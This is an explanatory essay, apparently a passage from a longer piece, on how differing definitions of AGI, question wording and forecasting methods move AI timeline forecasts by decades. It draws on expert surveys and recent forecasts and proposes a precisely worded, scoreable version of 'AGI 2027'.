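In a 2024 draft of their agenda, Korinek, Brynjolfsson and Agrawal accepted that any single indicator might lack a sharp boundary at which transformative AI begins. They suggested watching many indicators together, including some that could move early. Long-term interest rates might rise before growth does, since people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and companies have more reason to borrow. But government deficits also raise interest rates, and investors can be wrong about AI.

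Labour's share of national income, also on their list, could help show whether growth comes from an investment boom or from automation. While companies are building data centres, they compete for electricians and engineers, so wages should rise along with output. If AI is doing the work instead, output can grow while workers receive a shrinking share of it.

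## How the choice of definition moves the forecast date

If one person forecasts AGI for 2030 and another for 2100, they may agree about how quickly AI will improve but mean different events by "AGI". Some surveys give an idea of how much the definition matters, because the same people answer questions about several events.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey. About 15% of them took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers, including answers to two questions about full automation.

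One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both included instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

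These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do all or nearly all occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions to respondents at random, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap. The same gap appeared in the two earlier surveys, including the one described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

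| Survey | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question followed questions about lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs.

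People may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs they named are some evidence against this, since the largest category was computing and mathematics. Or they may have ignored the instruction about adoption. That mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND drafted mostly by language models, describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment, although the question's wording rules out that reading.

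The form of the question also affects the forecast date. AI Impacts gave half the respondents a set of years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half probabilities and asked for years. For all tasks, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 34 years and the second group's after 17. The years given were usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so the first group would not normally have given a probability for any date after 2073. For that group, the 2116 forecast comes from a curve that the researchers fitted to answers for earlier years.

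Grace and colleagues calculated the 50% dates by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year and finding when the average reached 50%, so these are also not the dates a typical respondent gave. If six people out of ten gave an event an 80% chance by 2050 and the other four gave it none, the average would be 48%, even though most of the group thought it likely. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions and reports the median expert's forecast instead. It puts the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

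The survey is therefore good evidence that wording can move a date by decades even when the event hardly changes, but poor evidence that automating every occupation will take 69 years longer than automating every task. The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is more useful for judging the effect of a stricter target, because it asked about different shares of the same thing. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do 60% of paid tasks within 10 years, and gave it even odds of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50, so going from 90% to 99% was expected to take as long as reaching 90%.

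### One panel, several targets

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters about AGI as part of its regular survey. Its definition was much more exact than most. The AI system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

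Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Its definition is strict about breadth, since a system that fails in a single occupation doesn't qualify, but lenient about cost. A system that cost $250 an hour to do the work of a $50-an-hour accountant would qualify, though few firms would use it. The definition in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest would have excluded such a system.

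Both dates depend on a condition that is easy to leave out when quoting them. The panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. They then said when this would happen if it did. The median expert put the first probability at 80%, so someone who held both median views would think AGI only 40% likely by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). On the same condition, the experts' median forecast makes AGI 75% likely by 2065. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches an unconditional 50% around 2057. This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but treating 2050 as the experts' even-odds date places AGI several years earlier than they do.

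The panelists were also predicting one another's opinions. If AGI arrived in 2040 and most of them took five years to accept it, the right answer would be 2045. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, readers thank the institute for correcting its description of another question of this kind. In a footnote to the 2026 results, the institute describes its AGI question in yet another way, as a forecast of when AI would beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a considerably higher bar than the 90th percentile.

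The same survey asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The panel gave dates about twenty years apart for two targets that people might both describe as "AI that can do a day's work". Because the same panel answered both questions in the same weeks, differences in evidence or general optimism can't explain the gap.

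Another survey question used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their impact on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 9 or 10 by 2040. They gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 assuming it arrived before 2100, or about 20% without that assumption. So they seem to think a change on the scale of agriculture is more likely by 2040 than AGI.

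The comparison is rough because the 35% is an average, which a few high answers can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. Respondents may also assign a technology to too high a level. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that transformative AI cannot arrive before AGI.

### Nearer targets, and a forecast without one

The AI Futures Project's automated coder, an AI that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep, is a much easier target than full automation. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of the reasons concerned faster progress, but Kokotajlo had also changed his view of what the milestone required, reducing the length of task that an automated coder would have to handle from three years to one. If the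 length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, as he estimated, this threefold reduction brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 × 4), or somewhat less if the doublings are getting faster.

Until August, the three forecasters hadn't agreed whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their documentation implied they were predicting what would actually happen, while some of them were assuming no slowdown. They settled on the no-slowdown assumption, so their dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and a government halt to AI research would not prove them wrong.

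However, differences in definition don't fully explain the differences in forecast dates. In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. This target requires a higher level of skill than the Forecasting Research Institute's, which requires AI to beat only the 90th percentile. If definitions explained the difference, the AI Futures Project's date should be later than that of the institute's panel, but it is two decades earlier.

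Some of the difference may come from the assumption that nobody slows AI down, and from METR's report on Anthropic, which came out after the panel had answered. But people also disagree about what automated AI research would lead to. The AI Futures Project expects an AI that surpasses human researchers to produce one that surpasses everyone else fairly soon. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's evidence is only about the automation of AI research, not that next step. Further progress might need data from fields that AI companies can't easily collect. This disagreement is factual, so agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle it. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that differing definitions cause only part of the disagreement, since people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

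The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, uses the phrase "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so it is unclear which event the date refers to. AGI in the sense Brockman meant at Astra's launch may have arrived in 2026. If the phrase refers to an automated coder, 2027 is a bold but defensible guess. If it refers to AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, 2027 is more than twenty years earlier than the median expert expects. The word "timelines" is also ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people may be counting down to, including the development of a particular capability, an impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer make a difference.

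One remedy is to apply the same definition to every forecaster. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, does this in its chart of how well-known forecasters' dates have changed. It defines AGI as AI that can automate most purely cognitive labour at better quality, speed and cost than humans, and admits that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely. The chart is probably still a fair guide to whether each person's forecast has moved earlier or later, since people seldom change their own definitions, but it is a worse guide to who expects AGI soonest.

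### How a forecast can come out below 1%

The 0.4% chance that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave "transformative AGI" by 2043 is the product of their estimates for ten steps:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The first two numbers are for algorithms and fast learning, and the next three are for cost, robots, and mass production of chips and electricity. The last five are for avoiding delays from regulation, AI itself, war, pandemics, and economic depression.

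The forecast includes steps for cost, robots and mass production because the contest defines AGI strictly. Someone who counted a single expensive system without a body as AGI could drop those three steps. The probabilities of the remaining seven multiply to 9%, about 23 times the result for all ten.

The method accounts for much of the remaining difference. A commenter on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' forum post asked what exactly the 60% for algorithms referred to. The argument for that number already drew on the many ways complicated projects go wrong, so later steps might count some of the same failures again. If they do, the product of the probabilities is too low.

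In the same discussion, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defended their estimates for the physical steps. They said they had tried to account for help from earlier kinds of AI, but that AGI itself couldn't speed up the building of the computers needed to create it. This reply is fair for the first AGI but weaker for the step from one expensive AGI to millions of cheap ones, because the expensive one could by then be working on the problem.

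Even without any double counting, a long chain of estimates is very sensitive to mild pessimism. Suppose that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders overestimated the chance of failure at every step by a factor of two, so that 60% should be 80%, 40% should be 70%, and so on:

| | Original estimates | Half the chance of failure at each step |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps | 0.4% | 12% |
| Without cost, robots and mass production | 9% | 36% |

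No single correction in the right-hand column looks outrageous for a forecast twenty years ahead, but together they multiply the result by 30. So the definition and the method matter about equally here. A reader who sees only "less than 1%" can't tell whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would become very capable. They gave even odds or better to most of their steps.

### What happened to the forecasts that could be scored

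Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2043 or 2050. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) looked at forecasts with measurable targets from the previous 18 months or so, including Todd's own, and found that most people had underestimated AI progress.

| Target | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
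| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Most of the other forecasters were less optimistic than Todd about both tests, so their errors were larger. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

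The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts repeated its survey with over 1,000 researchers, and the median answer was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. OpenAI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, came out in September 2026. The target was reasonably clear, but the forecast was off by about 28 years. A good definition lets people find out that a forecast was wrong and ask why, though it doesn't make the forecast accurate. According to Todd, one reason for the early misses is that AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, while many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

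So far, people have underestimated what AI would be able to do but have been about right about its economic effects. Todd, like most forecasters, had not expected large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and these have not appeared. This record is a reason to bring forward the date for AGI on a capability-based definition, but a much weaker reason to bring forward the date for transformative AI. Eighteen months is also a short test period, and mathematics and programming scores are among the measures that have improved fastest.

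### Rewriting "AGI 2027"

A checkable forecast must state what the AI has to do, how well, at what cost and with how much human help. It must also state whether the AI has to be in use or just able to do the work, who judges the outcome, and what happens if nobody runs the test. Without that last rule, a question can stay open for years, as Metaculus's question about weakly general AI has.

Readers can't tell from a year alone how likely the forecaster thinks the event is. Todd notes that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, described the most likely course of events, which is earlier than the median. Suppose somebody gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, with smaller chances after that. That forecast can be accurately summarized as 2027, the most likely single year, or as 2031, the year by which AGI becomes more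 likely than not.

Here is one way to turn "AGI 2027" into something that people could check. The 20% is only an example.

There is a 20% chance that an AI system on public sale by 31 December 2027 will pass this test. An evaluator named in advance draws 500 recent pieces of paid work at random from all mainly non-physical occupations, in proportion to the wages each occupation earns. The system receives the same instructions and files as the person who did the work, and must complete each piece without human help and for no more than that person was paid. It passes if it completes at least 450 pieces well enough that two out of three professionals in the field, not knowing who did the work, would accept them. The evaluator must finish by 30 June 2028, or the forecast is void. The 20% allows for the possibility that laws or company decisions slow AI down.

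People who think AGI should include physical work, or the ability to learn a new job over several months, will say this is the wrong test. They can write a different one and give it their own probability.

A forecast in this form can also be scored. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster above would get (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if a system passed and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if none did. An average over fifty such forecasts is much better evidence of a forecaster's judgment than a single result, which reveals little.

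The rewritten forecast does not cover how much the world will change. Anyone who thinks passing this test would transform the economy needs a separate forecast for that, for example that the World Bank will report world economic growth of at least 10% in some year before 2035.
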